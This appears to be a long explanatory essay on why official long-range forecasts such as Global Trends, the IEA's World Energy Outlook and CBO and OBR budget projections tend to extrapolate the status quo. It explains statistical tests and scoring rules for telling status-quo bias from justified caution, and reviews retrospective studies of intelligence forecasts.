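# Why official long-range forecasts tend to extrapolate the status quo, and what AI forecasting bodies can learn from it

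## Official foresight and what "extrapolating the status quo" can mean

Official foresight is published work on the long-range future by a government, an intergovernmental agency or a body they commission. It covers subjects such as pensions, energy, war and technology, and usually looks ten to thirty years ahead, sometimes fifty. Critics have long complained that these documents assume too much continuity and describe a future that resembles the present, with an older population and somewhat more of whatever was already growing. Governments now also commission reports on the future of artificial intelligence and rely on appointed experts and reviewers to produce them, and the complaint has extended to these reports.

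The broadest example of official foresight is *Global Trends*, a series by the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies. From 1997 the council published an edition every four years, each looking some 15 to 20 years ahead. The seventh, *Global Trends 2040*, appeared in March 2021. In the foreword, the council says it is not offering a "specific prediction of the world in 2040". The report starts with projections for demography, the environment, economics and technology, in which the analysts had reasonable confidence. It then covers how societies and states might respond, which they considered less certain because it depends on human choices, and ends with five scenarios.

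The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the World Energy Outlook every year. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, ranks it among the most influential annual accounts of where energy use and emissions are heading. The 2026 edition has three main scenarios. One assumes that governments do only what they have already put into law, another adds their firmly developed plans, and the third works backwards from net-zero emissions in 2050.

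Budget agencies produce the third kind. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), created in 1974, projects federal spending, revenue and debt over 30 years. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), founded in 2010, looks 50 years ahead. These documents are narrower than Global Trends and much more explicit about their assumptions, so it is easier to see what "continuity" consists of in them.

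### Forecast, projection and scenario

A forecast is a statement of what its maker expects, such as "debt will reach 175% of GDP in 2056." A projection is a statement of what follows if certain assumptions hold, whether or not anyone expects them to. The debt forecast becomes a projection if it begins "if Congress leaves today's laws alone." A scenario is a description of something that could happen, such as a bond market panic that forces spending cuts in 2040, and is usually one of a set.

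Actual documents mix the three. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) explains that the agency's analysts do not try to guess how Congress will change the law. They do aim for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under a given set of policies, so their projection is in effect a forecast of everything except legislation. CBO has good reason to leave legislation out, because the baseline serves as a neutral benchmark against which Congress can measure a proposed bill. In a 2020 version of the same guidance, CBO wrote that projections for that purpose "are not intended to predict budgetary or economic outcomes".

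The distinction between forecasts and projections matters when judging their accuracy. A forecast is wrong if the outcome differs from it, but a projection can miss either because the analysts misjudged what would follow from their assumptions or because the assumptions stopped holding, and only the first is plainly their error. CBO says its February 2026 outlook assumed trade policy as it stood on 20 November 2025. The Supreme Court then ruled a large group of tariffs illegal after CBO had finalised its long-term data but before it published them. CBO may have calculated the debt figure correctly from its assumptions, but as a forecast the figure was already out of date when it was released.

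Many people did read the projection as a forecast. CRFB's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*, from a Washington group that campaigns for lower deficits, begins by saying "The national debt will rise to 175%" of GDP by 2056, though it later mentions the tariff ruling. The Senate Budget Committee's *Merkley Statement on CBO Long Term Budget Outlook*, from the office of the committee's senior Democrat, Jeff Merkley, also uses "will". The House Budget Committee's *Chairman Arrington Statement on CBO Long-Term Budget Outlook* (2026), from the committee's Republican chairman, keeps the word "projected" but says the figures confirm "what we already know". *Chart of the week* (2026), from the accountants' institute ICAEW, contains both readings. Its headline uses the phrase "long-term fiscal forecast", but the text says the OBR's projections "will not come to pass".

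Commentators have also presented the other two products as predictions. *The National Intelligence Council Paints a Grim Future of 'Disruption'*, in World Politics Review, described the 2017 edition of Global Trends as what American intelligence experts "expect in coming decades". The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, wrote that the IEA "expects" oil demand to reach 113 million barrels a day by 2050, a figure from only one of the IEA's scenarios.

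Some people treat projections as forecasts out of carelessness, and others because it is useful to them. The fact sheet *Why International Energy Agency projections should not be misinterpreted as forecasts* describes the misuse as both accidental and deliberate. But the producers bear part of the responsibility. The National Intelligence Council's web page *What We Do* describes Global Trends as identifying developments "likely to shape world events", which is the language of forecasting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Hits and Misses* points out that a scenario has to be plausible to be of practical use. Publishing a scenario therefore conveys a judgement about what is plausible. A planner who needs a single number will probably take the middle line of the official chart, however the chart is labelled.

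The IEA objects that none of its scenarios has ever been a forecast, as it wrote in a set of answers to common questions, IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020). It responded similarly to the criticism that it had underestimated wind and solar power, saying that its projections reflected the policies of the time and that governments later adopted stronger ones. That is a fair answer to the extent that new policies caused the underestimate, but it does not cover the analysts' own assumptions about technology.

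### Four things a forecaster can hold constant

Suppose that a stock of something (installed machines, say) stands at 100 and has been growing 30% a year. A year ago it was about 77, so the latest yearly increase was about 23. A forecaster who wants to assume that things carry on as they are has three simple rules to choose from, and they give these results after *t* years:

| What stays constant | Rule | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
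|---|---|---|---|---|
| The level | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The yearly increase | 100 + 23.1 × *t* | 123 | 215 | 331 |
| The growth rate | 100 × 1.3^*t* | 130 | 371 | 1,379 |

All three rules extrapolate the status quo, yet by the tenth year the largest forecast is nearly fourteen times the smallest. Holding the yearly increase constant implies a sharp slowdown in the growth rate, from 23% in the first year to about 7.5% in the tenth, even though it looks like continued growth. Holding the growth rate constant adds 318 units in the tenth year alone, almost as much as the entire stock under the middle rule. After one year, however, the two growing paths stand at 123 and 130, a gap that ordinary noise could hide. A short record of success is therefore weak evidence about which rule to trust over a decade.

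What counts as extrapolating the status quo also depends on the quantity being measured. In the Current Policies Scenario of the 2025 World Energy Outlook, annual additions of solar power stall at around 540 gigawatts until 2035, according to the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*. Yearly installations are flat in this scenario, but total installed capacity still grows by about the same amount each year.

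The bottom row is not always the realistic one, because extending a growth rate can overstate change as badly as freezing a level can understate it. *Foresight Myths, Debunked*, from the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives the example of a world population graph that used to appear in German schoolbooks. The graph made exponential growth look inevitable, until birth rates changed and the models had to be revised.

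The fourth thing a forecaster can hold constant is the set of policies and institutions around the quantity, but the forecaster must first decide what "unchanged" means. Suppose that half of the 30% growth in the example depends on a subsidy that, by law, ends after three years. Two forecasters could both claim to hold policy constant and still get different results. One applies the law as written and gets three years of growth at 30% and seven at 15%, which comes to about 584. The other assumes that the legislature will renew the subsidy, as it always has, and gets 1,379 again.

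Real budgets pose this problem. Under current law, US federal debt rises from 99% of GDP to 175% in 2056. Auerbach and Gale (2026) calculate in *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook* that it would reach 211% if Congress instead extended the temporary tax cuts of 2025 and maintained government services. The British case is more complicated because there are three candidates for unchanged policy on income tax. By default, the law raises the thresholds at which people start to pay each rate in line with prices. Recent governments have frozen most of them. The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) raises them with earnings in its baseline, which keeps the shape of the tax system as it is. Following the legal default is the most literal version of "no change", but it would transform the tax system. It would bring in 47% of GDP in 2075-76 instead of 41%, before any wider economic effects,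 and make a full-time worker on the minimum wage a higher-rate taxpayer by the late 2060s.

The same OBR report contains all four kinds of constancy. The birth rate stays close to its present level of about 1.4 children per woman, net migration adds 230,000 people a year from 2031, productivity grows at a steady 1.4% a year, and tax and spending policy keeps its structure. The OBR's forecast for productivity growth over the next few years averages 0.9%, so even the steady rate is not simply the current one. How far back a forecaster looks for a trend can matter as much as the choice of rule. If the part of productivity growth that does not come from extra capital or labour stayed at its average since the 2008 financial crisis, debt would rise almost two and a half times as fast as in the baseline.

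Projecting constant policy can still produce large changes, and over a long enough period it can lead to a point where policy has to change. In ICAEW's chart, British public debt rises on the baseline from 94% of GDP to 300% in fifty years, and the OBR itself considers it implausible that any government could stay on such a path. The baseline also departs well away from experience by leaving out shocks for half a century, since the OBR estimates from the recent record that a major one occurs about every nine years.

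### From commission to evaluation

The OBR's report, published on 7 July 2026, is also convenient to study because its foreword records most of the steps in its production.

The tendency to extrapolate the status quo begins with what official forecasters are asked to produce. A 2011 Act requires the OBR to report on whether the public finances are sustainable, and the OBR interprets this as a question about present policy, which it must therefore hold constant. American law goes further by requiring projections under current law, as CBO explains in its account of the baseline's legal foundations. The assumption of continuity is thus set before the analysis begins, and analysts cannot remove it, though both agencies publish alternatives beside it.

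Official forecasters also take many of their assumptions from elsewhere. The OBR takes its population figures from the national statistics office, whose main projection extends historical trends with advice from experts. It takes the first five years from its own March forecast, which includes the government's plan to cut borrowing. The OBR notes that successive governments have postponed similar plans, so the risk here is assuming too much change. Cut-off dates create the opposite risk. For its 2026 scenarios, the IEA counted policies up to August, when most governments had not yet had time to work out long-term responses to the conflict in the Middle East. Evans reports that the main scenarios barely moved despite what the agency calls the largest energy shock in history. The modellers also do not try to anticipate technological breakthroughs, according to the IEA's *Global Energy and Climate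 Model* (2026), and they give every scenario the same population and economic growth, so scenarios that look diverse on energy do not vary on those two points.

The drafters then consult widely. The OBR drew on officials from across government and on analysts from more than a dozen outside institutes. Global Trends relied on outsiders even more, because secret information hardly helps beyond a year or so, as a former chair of the council recalls (Treverton (2021), in *Global Trends*). For the 2017 edition, the council spoke with more than 2,500 people in over 35 countries, according to Intelligence Community News' *National Intelligence Council releases Global Trends report*. Consulting this many people protects against a narrow view only if the drafters keep the unusual answers. If they write down what most people said, the text will tend towards the conventional expectation.

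The OBR's text is the collective view of a small committee, and two members signed the foreword. Global Trends likewise gave the council's own view, which did not have to be a position agreed by all the intelligence agencies. When many governments must approve the wording, far more people can remove an unusual claim.

Review and release followed within a week. The Treasury, which had been in contact with the authors throughout, received the main conclusions on 1 July and the final text on 3 July. The committee states that no minister, adviser or official pressed it to alter anything. But review can preserve old numbers even without pressure. At CBO, staff at several levels and outside specialists check each report, and every product has to agree with the agency's common economic and budget projections. This is sensible, but an analyst who wants to change one assumption may have to reopen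 many others. After release, news coverage can obscure the condition. AJ Bell's *UK debt will grow "explosively" if not addressed by governments* describes the OBR as "predicting" in the second paragraph and gives its warning that the scenarios are not forecasts in the fifth.

The last step is evaluation, where an agency could discover that it habitually assumes too little change. CBO regularly compares its projections with outcomes, and *Global Trends 2040* reviewed earlier editions for lessons. For the longest horizons, feedback is very slow. The OBR made its first long-term projections in 2011, so nobody can fully score a fifty-year path from that year until 2061. Until then, the main evidence is how much the agency revises its own figures. These revisions can be large. Between the 2024 and 2026 reports, the projected British population for 2074 fell by around 10 million, mostly because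 the statisticians now assume 110,000 fewer net migrants a year.

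## How to tell status-quo bias from justified caution

Status-quo bias is a systematic tendency to predict less change than the evidence available at the time justified. An agency that checks its old forecasts will usually find that the world changed more than it predicted, but that finding alone is weak evidence of the bias, because the best possible forecaster would have a similar record.

### Why good forecasts vary less than reality

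The forecast that minimizes average squared error for a fair die is 3.5 on every roll, even though the outcomes range from 1 to 6. A forecaster who instead guessed a number from 1 to 6 at random each time would produce a sequence that looks more like real rolls, but would double the average squared error.

Forecasters usually know more about their subject than this, but the same logic applies to whatever they do not know. Suppose that a forecast is the expected value of the outcome given present information. The error is then uncorrelated with the forecast, because a forecaster could have used any correlation to improve the forecast. It follows that

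variance of outcomes = variance of forecasts + variance of errors

Suppose ten-year growth differs between countries with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and information available today accounts for 36% of the variance. The total variance of 100 then splits into 36 for the best possible forecasts from this information and 64 for their errors, which gives standard deviations of 6 and 8 points. The best possible forecasts are therefore only 60% as spread out as the outcomes. Mincer and Zarnowitz showed in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (1969) that even unbiased and efficient forecasts tend to understate change.

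Missing a surprise does not prove that a forecaster was biased. A forecaster who gave a regime a 10% chance of collapse was right to treat survival as the central case, and a single collapse does not show that the 10% was wrong.

Good forecasts should also vary less at longer horizons, because present information accounts for less of what happens. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, turn this into a test that does not require outcomes. If an agency's long-range forecasts vary more than its short-range forecasts of the same quantity, it cannot be making the best use of its information. When they applied a set of such tests to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of growth and inflation, they found flaws that conventional tests often missed. This makes the test attractive for fifty-year projections, whose outcomes won't be known for decades.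 But it checks only whether forecasts are consistent with one another, so consistent forecasts with no relation to the real economy would pass.

The variance argument justifies a cautious central forecast but not a narrow range around it. In the growth example, if the errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range would have to extend about 10 points on either side of the forecast.

### Five tests

Let *A* be the actual change since the date of the forecast and *F* the change that the forecaster predicted. An evaluator with many such pairs, or with many stated probabilities or ranges, can run the following tests:

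| Test | Formula | Sign of status-quo bias |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error | average of (*A* − *F*) | Above 0, for quantities on a rising trend |
| Skill score | 1 − (average of (*A* − *F*)² ÷ average of *A*²) | Near 0, which is hardly better than assuming no change |
| Regression slope | *A* = *a* + *b* × *F* + error | *b* above 1 |
| Calibration | share of events that occurred among those given probability *p*, minus *p* | Above 0, for discontinuities |
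| Coverage | share of outcomes inside the stated ranges, minus the promised share | Below 0, with most misses on the side of greater change |

The mean signed error shows whether forecasts were too low or too high on average. In Mincer and Zarnowitz's sample of American business forecasts from 1953 to 1963, forecasters underestimated 43 of 64 increases in national output and overestimated 21. For industrial production the split was 28 to 23, which could easily be chance. Mincer and Zarnowitz concluded that forecasters were mainly too conservative about growth in series with an upward trend. When some quantities rise and others fall, the evaluator should sort them by the trend visible when the forecast was made, because sorting them by the outcome would make even ideal forecasts appear to underestimate change.

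The skill score compares the forecast's squared error with that of the no-change forecast, for which *F* is zero. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast worse than assuming no change scores below zero. Simple benchmarks can be hard to beat (in a 2022 tournament, simple algorithms did better than individual forecasters), but a forecast can also get a respectable score while greatly understating change. Suppose the stock of machines from the previous section grows from 100 to 800 in ten years. The forecaster who held the yearly increase constant predicted 331, which gives a skill score of 0.55 even though the forecast included only a third of the growth.

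The regression slope separates bias from caution most directly. If forecasts are ideal, the slope is exactly 1, however little they vary. If a timid forecaster halved every ideal forecast in the growth example before publishing it, the slope would be 2, because actual changes would be on average twice the published ones. Yet the average squared error would rise only from 64 to 73, compared with 100 for assuming no change. Because the increase is so small, an agency that looks only at the size of its errors could easily overlook this timidity.

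The slope and the mean error can also suggest opposite biases. In one set of forecasts from Mincer and Zarnowitz's sample, the average predicted yearly rise in output was $17.5 billion and the actual average was $19.8 billion, but the slope was 0.75. These forecasts understated average growth but exaggerated the differences between years, although errors in the data the forecasters started from may explain part of the low slope. If a forecaster always predicts no change, the slope is undefined because *F* never varies.

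A slope other than 1 can have innocent causes. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) points out that forecasters with noisy data do well to shrink their estimates towards zero, accepting some bias in exchange for less variance, and that they then fail tests of this kind. The slope can also be misleading when people act on the forecast. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) finds that if decision makers react in ways the forecaster cannot fully predict, even the best forecast can have a slope near zero or below it. This matters for official foresight, which often exists to provoke a reaction. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, recounts that the commander of Estonia's defence forces told his intelligence chief that failure was part of the chief's job description. If the chief warns of war and the country mobilises, the mobilisation may deter the attack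 and make the warning look wrong.

If a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated, a financial crisis should occur in about 10% of the years for which they gave it a 10% chance, as Tichy explains in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023). Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by security officials from NATO members and partners and found them overwhelmingly overconfident. Canadian intelligence analysts, by contrast, were underconfident in their strategic forecasts, and *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) reports that making their probabilities more extreme removed much of the error. Neither result shows whether officials understate change, because an overconfident analyst can be too sure of a coup as well as too sure of stability. To find out, an evaluator has to check calibration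 separately on the questions where "yes" means a break with the present.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still useless if they always use an event's long-run average frequency as its probability. Coverage has the same weakness, since a wide enough range contains almost any outcome. Calibration and coverage are therefore worth testing alongside the skill score.

### Twenty possible discontinuities

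Suppose an agency lists 20 possible discontinuities over the next 20 years, such as a war, a sovereign default or a technical breakthrough. One forecaster gives each a 5% chance and another gives each a 30% chance. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better.

If one event occurs, the first forecaster scores (0.95² + 19 × 0.05²) ÷ 20 = 0.0475, and the second scores (0.7² + 19 × 0.3²) ÷ 20 = 0.11. If four occur, the scores are 0.1825 and 0.17. Four is the smallest number of events at which the second forecaster is ahead.

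Suppose each event really had a 20% chance, independently of the others. The forecaster who said 30% was closer to the truth and had the better expected score. But there is about a 41% chance that three or fewer of the 20 events occur, in which case the evaluator will rank the less accurate forecaster first. With 100 such questions, the chance of this error is still about 27%.

Luck can favour an alarmist too, but an early evaluation mostly helps the forecaster who expects continuity. If the risk is constant, an event with a 20% chance of happening over twenty years has only about a 5% chance of happening in the first five. An evaluator checking 20 such events after five years should expect about one to have happened. Counting the rest as non-events would put the 5% forecaster ahead 98% of the time. The wait is much longer for rare catastrophes. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers,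 2022) summarises sceptics' view that it may take centuries to discover who is well calibrated about such events, and that even then there will be only one run of history to go by.

A track record is even less informative when the events are correlated. A war between great powers, for example, could also cause a default, an energy shock and a collapse in trade. In the extreme case, where one cause produces either all 20 events or none, the 20 questions amount to one. The 5% forecaster then scores better 80% of the time, even though the true chance of each event is still 20%. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between every pair of events, the 20 questions give about as much information on how often discontinuities happen as four independent ones (20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 4.2). For the same reason, a single bad decade in which many of the events happen is weaker evidence for an alarmist's forecasts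 than the number of events suggests.

### The golden rule of forecasting

In *Golden rule of forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) argue that forecasters should be conservative, which they define as staying consistent with cumulative knowledge about the situation and about forecasting methods. They derived 28 guidelines from this rule, and 102 of the 105 papers they found with relevant comparisons supported the guidelines. Ignoring a single guideline raised forecast errors by more than 40% on average.

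Several of the guidelines amount to forecasting less change. For unstable series, they recommend damping the trend, which means letting it fade over the forecast period. This cut errors by 12% on average across eight papers. They also recommend damping when the forecast looks further ahead than the data go back. If the trend runs against the known causes, they recommend ignoring it, which cut errors by about 31%. They also warn against relying on a recent trend. One model, for example, predicted rising fertility from five years of data but falling fertility from thirty.

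This evidence does support caution, but most of it comes from much shorter horizons than those of official foresight. In the comparisons on contrary trends, for example, "long-range" meant six years ahead for annual data. The rule also doesn't always favour the status quo. Armstrong and colleagues began with the idea that uncertain forecasters should predict less change, but dropped it because the accumulated evidence sometimes supports a large change. Their example is Moore's Law, the doubling of computer performance roughly every two years. After half a century of doubling, they wrote, forecasting a slowdown would not be conservative without strong evidence that the causes had changed.

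That definition makes the rule easier to defend but harder to apply, because people disagree about what cumulative knowledge implies. Armstrong and colleagues cite an audit of the UN climate panel's warming forecasts, which found violations of 72 of 89 forecasting principles. A climate scientist could reply that the forecasts rest on well-established physics and so are conservative by that same definition. Because the audit examined only procedures, it can't settle this disagreement, but comparing the forecasts with actual temperatures can.

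Other forecasting researchers accepted much of the advice but did not agree that it applies generally. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, reanalysed 998 monthly series and found that a damped trend did best overall. On stable series, however, a more complex statistical method was about 35% more accurate than simple ones. They concluded that the rule suits the "average" situation and that forecasters should look at the particular case. *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?* (2015) called for more work on whether the principles extend to probabilities and ranges, which forecasters need for discontinuities. Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *The golden rule of forecasting*, pointed to the importance of highly improbable events. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015) replied in *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated* that the critics had not challenged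 the rule's logic or evidence. That may be so, but evidence about average error cannot answer an objection about rare events that matter more than the average.

### Unequal costs of error

Squared error penalizes a missed catastrophe and a false alarm equally when the forecasts are off by the same amount, but governments rarely consider them equally bad. Suppose a government can guard against each of the 20 discontinuities at a cost of 10, and loses 100 for each one that occurs unguarded. It should take the precaution whenever the probability exceeds 10%. If it believes the 30% forecaster, it guards against all 20 and pays 200. If it believes the 5% forecaster, it does nothing. When three events occur, the 5% forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.1375 against 0.15, but a government that believed that forecaster loses 300 instead of 200.

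Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain how this happens in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. With calibrated probabilities, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the event exceeds the ratio of the precaution's cost to the loss it prevents. The Brier score averages the losses from such decisions over all ratios from 0 to 1, weighting each ratio equally. Catastrophes involve only the lowest ratios, which make up a small part of that average. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, puts more weight on ratios near 0 and 1. If an event's true probability is 5%, forecasting 0.5% instead makes the expected Brier score only 4% worse but the expected logarithmic score 36% worse. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that the choice between these scores can also change how methods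 for combining forecasts rank. Flores and colleagues propose versions of both scores that average only over the ratios relevant to the decision. An evaluator would have to choose those ratios in advance.

The fact that missing a threat would do more harm than a false alarm does not by itself justify a higher probability. Tetlock and colleagues separate the forecaster's job of estimating the chance from the policymaker's job of deciding when to sound the alarm. They accept that logarithmic scoring suits rare disasters better, but argue that anyone who calls for precaution is making a tacit probability judgement, since no government can guard against every worst case. They also show how false alarms increase as a hypothetical skilled forecaster tries to catch more threats. Catching half of the real threats means raising false alarms on 16% of non-threats, and catching 99% means raising them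 on 90%.

An official report may leave out a possible collapse because the agency believes collapse is very unlikely, or because it decided that a warning would do more harm than good. Only the first could be a forecasting error. Outsiders can tell the two apart if the agency publishes its probabilities, but not from a narrative alone.

### Hindsight and vague wording

Critics of official foresight often start with a list of famous surprises and look up what forecasters had said beforehand. Choosing cases this way would distort the result even if the critics had no hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as having been more predictable than it was. Hindsight bias also makes the test look fair.

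*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) used a simulation of 10,000 outcomes to show that judging forecasters only by extreme events can make the worse one look better. Each outcome combined a part that a perfect forecaster could know with unpredictable noise, which made up two-thirds of the variance. An "extremist" added 2.5 to each of the perfect forecaster's predictions. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster had an average squared error of 0.67, compared with 6.96 for the extremist. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was 1.61.

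Forecasters have been judged in hindsight. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after an earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people, in a case about their failure to warn the public. The scientists won their appeal, but the official's conviction stood. Evaluators can avoid judging in hindsight by choosing the list of questions before the outcomes are known and grouping them by what the forecaster said. A fair list also includes upheavals that people expected but that never happened.

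Vague forecasts can be impossible to score. "Serious disruption remains possible", for example, is compatible with any outcome. Riehle reports that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, in a 1951 review of its own work, admitted wording some judgements ambiguously enough to leave itself a wide margin of error. He also reports that only 80% of forecasts in a Canadian study were clear enough to score, and that a 2016 review of US naval intelligence rated 45% of judgements as unclear.

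Leaving out the unclear judgements can bias the evaluation. If drafters hedge most when they write about upheaval, the remaining judgements will mostly concern continuity, and the evaluator will have little evidence about the cases in dispute. Including the unclear judgements makes the result depend on how strictly the evaluator reads them. Suppose that four of the 20 discontinuities are too vaguely worded to settle, and that one of the other 16 has clearly happened. A strict reader would count one event and a generous reader would count five, which is enough to reverse the ranking of the two forecasters.

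## What retrospective studies found about intelligence, military and think-tank forecasts

Evaluators have rarely applied such tests to official forecasts that look ten years or more ahead. Large samples of forecasts with stated probabilities exist mainly for intelligence forecasts of less than a year. For longer horizons, the evidence comes from experts who graded old technology forecasts and from critics who compared passages in old reports with later events. In *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022), James Wirtz and Roger George looked back at *Global Trends 2025* and concluded that several analytical biases had shaped it. They also noted that scholars and practitioners had spent little time studying what makes such forecasts accurate or mistaken.

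### Errors in both directions in Global Trends

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the psychologist Philip Tetlock criticised the series in *How the intelligence community can better see into the future* (2012). They concentrated on the first two editions, *Global Trends 2010* from 1997 and *Global Trends 2015* from 2000, because it was too early to judge the next two. They did not calculate a score. Their main criticism was that the council treated conventional wisdom as a blueprint for the next 15 to 20 years. Much of what the first edition got right, such as the continued integration of Western Europe, was already under way in 1997. The council fully accepted the rise of China only in the edition it wrote in 2004, when China had plainly been rising for years.

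Some of this was deliberate. The first edition concentrated on "evolutionary" changes on the grounds that truly disruptive ones were too rare and too difficult to predict. Its lack of upheavals is therefore weak evidence of how likely they were thought to be.

Other critics added to the list of errors. The Washington Times (2012) interviewed Horowitz and Tetlock and went through the early editions, and the intelligence newsletter NightWatch reviewed the 1997 edition in Townhall's *A Look at Government Predictions from 1997* (2012). These are the clearest forecasts that the three critiques discuss:

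| Edition | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | North Korea will be transformed and military tension on the peninsula will end | The regime survived and tested nuclear weapons | Too much change |
| 1997 | The nation-state system will decline | It did not, and the 2008 crisis made state safety nets more important | Too much change |
| 1997 | The loss of authority by Russia's central government will not be easily reversed | The central government regained its authority | Extended a recent trend |
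| 1997 | Internal problems will keep China from becoming the region's dominant military power by 2010 | Correct as worded, but the authors missed how fast China was rising | Too little change |
| 1997 | Saddam Hussein will no longer rule Iraq by 2010 | He lost power in 2003 | None |
| 2000 | World growth will return to the high levels of the 1960s and early 1970s | The 2008 financial crisis | Extended a recent boom |
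| 2000 | Terrorists will keep attacking US military and diplomatic facilities abroad | Al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington in 2001 | Too little change |

Only the errors on China and terrorism clearly fit the complaint that official forecasters expect too little change. The council expected too much change in North Korea and the nation-state. It also expected world growth to speed up, and a forecaster who assumed the existing rate would continue would probably have done better.

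The forecasts seem to reflect what well-informed people believed at the time, and some of those beliefs were about large changes. Critics describe the same pattern in later editions. *Alternative Worlds*, a review of the 2030 edition in the Claremont Review of Books, called it a linear extrapolation of accepted wisdom, but the accepted wisdom it described was that American power was declining and Western dominance was ending. NightWatch found the theme of steady American decline in every edition up to 2012, with a different reason each time. If NightWatch is right that the decline did not happen, a forecast of unchanged American power would have been more accurate.

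Critics largely agree on the facts but disagree about how bad the record is. NightWatch could hardly imagine an assessment more wrong than the 1997 edition, and argued that nearly all its judgments assumed, without saying so, that economic growth would continue, so one crisis made most of them fail together. On the 2000 edition, Pavgi (2014), in *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015*, asked whether anyone can predict chaos and answered "sort of". Treverton (2021), in *Lessons in Thinking about the Future*, thought the same edition had done "pretty well", apart from too much straight-line projection. Treverton was chairing the council when 2015 arrived, so he was judging his own institution's work. But it would be hard to prove him wrong, because nobody had decided in advance which forecasts counted most.

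The wording of these forecasts makes them harder to score. Horowitz and Tetlock counted 220 uses of "could" in *Global Trends 2025* and 110 in *Global Trends 2020*. The 2000 edition devoted a page to possible discontinuities, including turmoil in Egypt, which happened, and an alliance of China, India and Russia, which did not. Treverton credits *Global Trends 2020* with describing almost exactly what Covid-19 later did, although only as a possibility. Planners may well benefit from reading about such possibilities, but they are weak evidence of forecasting skill, because readers remember the ones that came true and nobody counts the others against the forecasters.

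Horowitz and Tetlock conceded that some of their criticisms were not entirely fair. Global Trends did not, for example, pad its record by predicting another decade of peace between France and Germany. Leaving out the safest predictions of continuity also affects the direction of error, because the remaining predictions will include a higher share of predicted changes, and probably more mistakes.

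In Duck of Minerva's *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), the political scientist Jon Western argued that accuracy may be the wrong standard for judging forecasts, because governments act on them and so change the future that was forecast. He also suspected that such reports reveal more about the present than about the future.

### Agencies that checked their own estimates

American intelligence agencies ran into Western's problem when they reviewed their own work between 1955 and 1962. One estimate suggested Brazil would move further to the left, but it did not, partly because Washington decided to give it substantial economic aid. A review of ten years of estimates on India noted that some forecasts may have failed because US officials changed policy after reading them.

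The agencies completed nearly 150 of these "validity studies", mostly on estimates from a year or more earlier. They sorted judgments into those that had held up, those that had not and those that nobody could yet assess, but used no standard scoring rule and gave no percentages. Most of the studies concluded that the main judgments had been sound. These conclusions are not very strong evidence of accuracy, because the agencies that had helped write an estimate also supplied the critiques of it.

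In 1958, Abbot Smith reviewed more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union produced by the office where he was deputy head. He found hundreds of judgments, most of them sound, and three serious errors. The estimators had not foreseen how Soviet policy would change after Stalin's death, the Soviet move into the Middle East in 1955 or the upheavals in Eastern Europe in 1956. Smith noted that the most important errors were all political and came from resistance to the idea that the Soviet bloc would change.

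Smith had read the whole set of estimates, not just the famous failures, and he clearly diagnosed status-quo bias. Even so, he did not think he had found a recurring tendency that the office could correct, and other validity studies found errors in the opposite direction. In 1956, for instance, the estimators gave slightly better than even odds of a settlement in Algeria within a year, but the war continued. By contrast, estimates of China's economic growth in the late 1950s were too low.

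Smith later gave up on the idea of a batting average. In a 1969 article he estimated that someone would have to check about 25,000 judgments, and he objected that many were too easy to be worth counting. In the 1970s, another attempt kept a running score of political estimates for one year, but it failed because half of the predicted events never reached a clear result.

More recent work in Canada avoided some of these problems because the analysts had stated numerical probabilities. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, extracted 1,514 forecasts from reports that one strategic intelligence unit wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. Subject experts determined what had happened. The analysts' probabilities were on the correct side of 50% for 94% of the forecasts, and their average Brier score was 0.074. A forecaster who gave every event the same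 probability, equal to the share of events in the sample that occurred, would have scored a worse 0.240.

The Canadian analysts' underconfidence was greatest on questions that were harder or more important to policymakers. The correction that worked best changed a 10% forecast to less than 1%, which means that events the analysts considered very unlikely hardly ever happened. If those events were mostly wars and coups, the analysts slightly overstated the risk of upheaval.

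Mandel and Barnes did not separate forecasts of change from forecasts of continuity, so it is unclear whether the events were mostly wars and coups. In one of their examples, analysts gave a 9 in 10 chance that distrust between a country and an armed or political group would keep them from forming a stronger alliance. In another, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The first event is continuity and the second is change, but the analysts expected continuity in both cases. Both forecasts would score well in any quiet period, whether or not the analysts had a status-quo bias.

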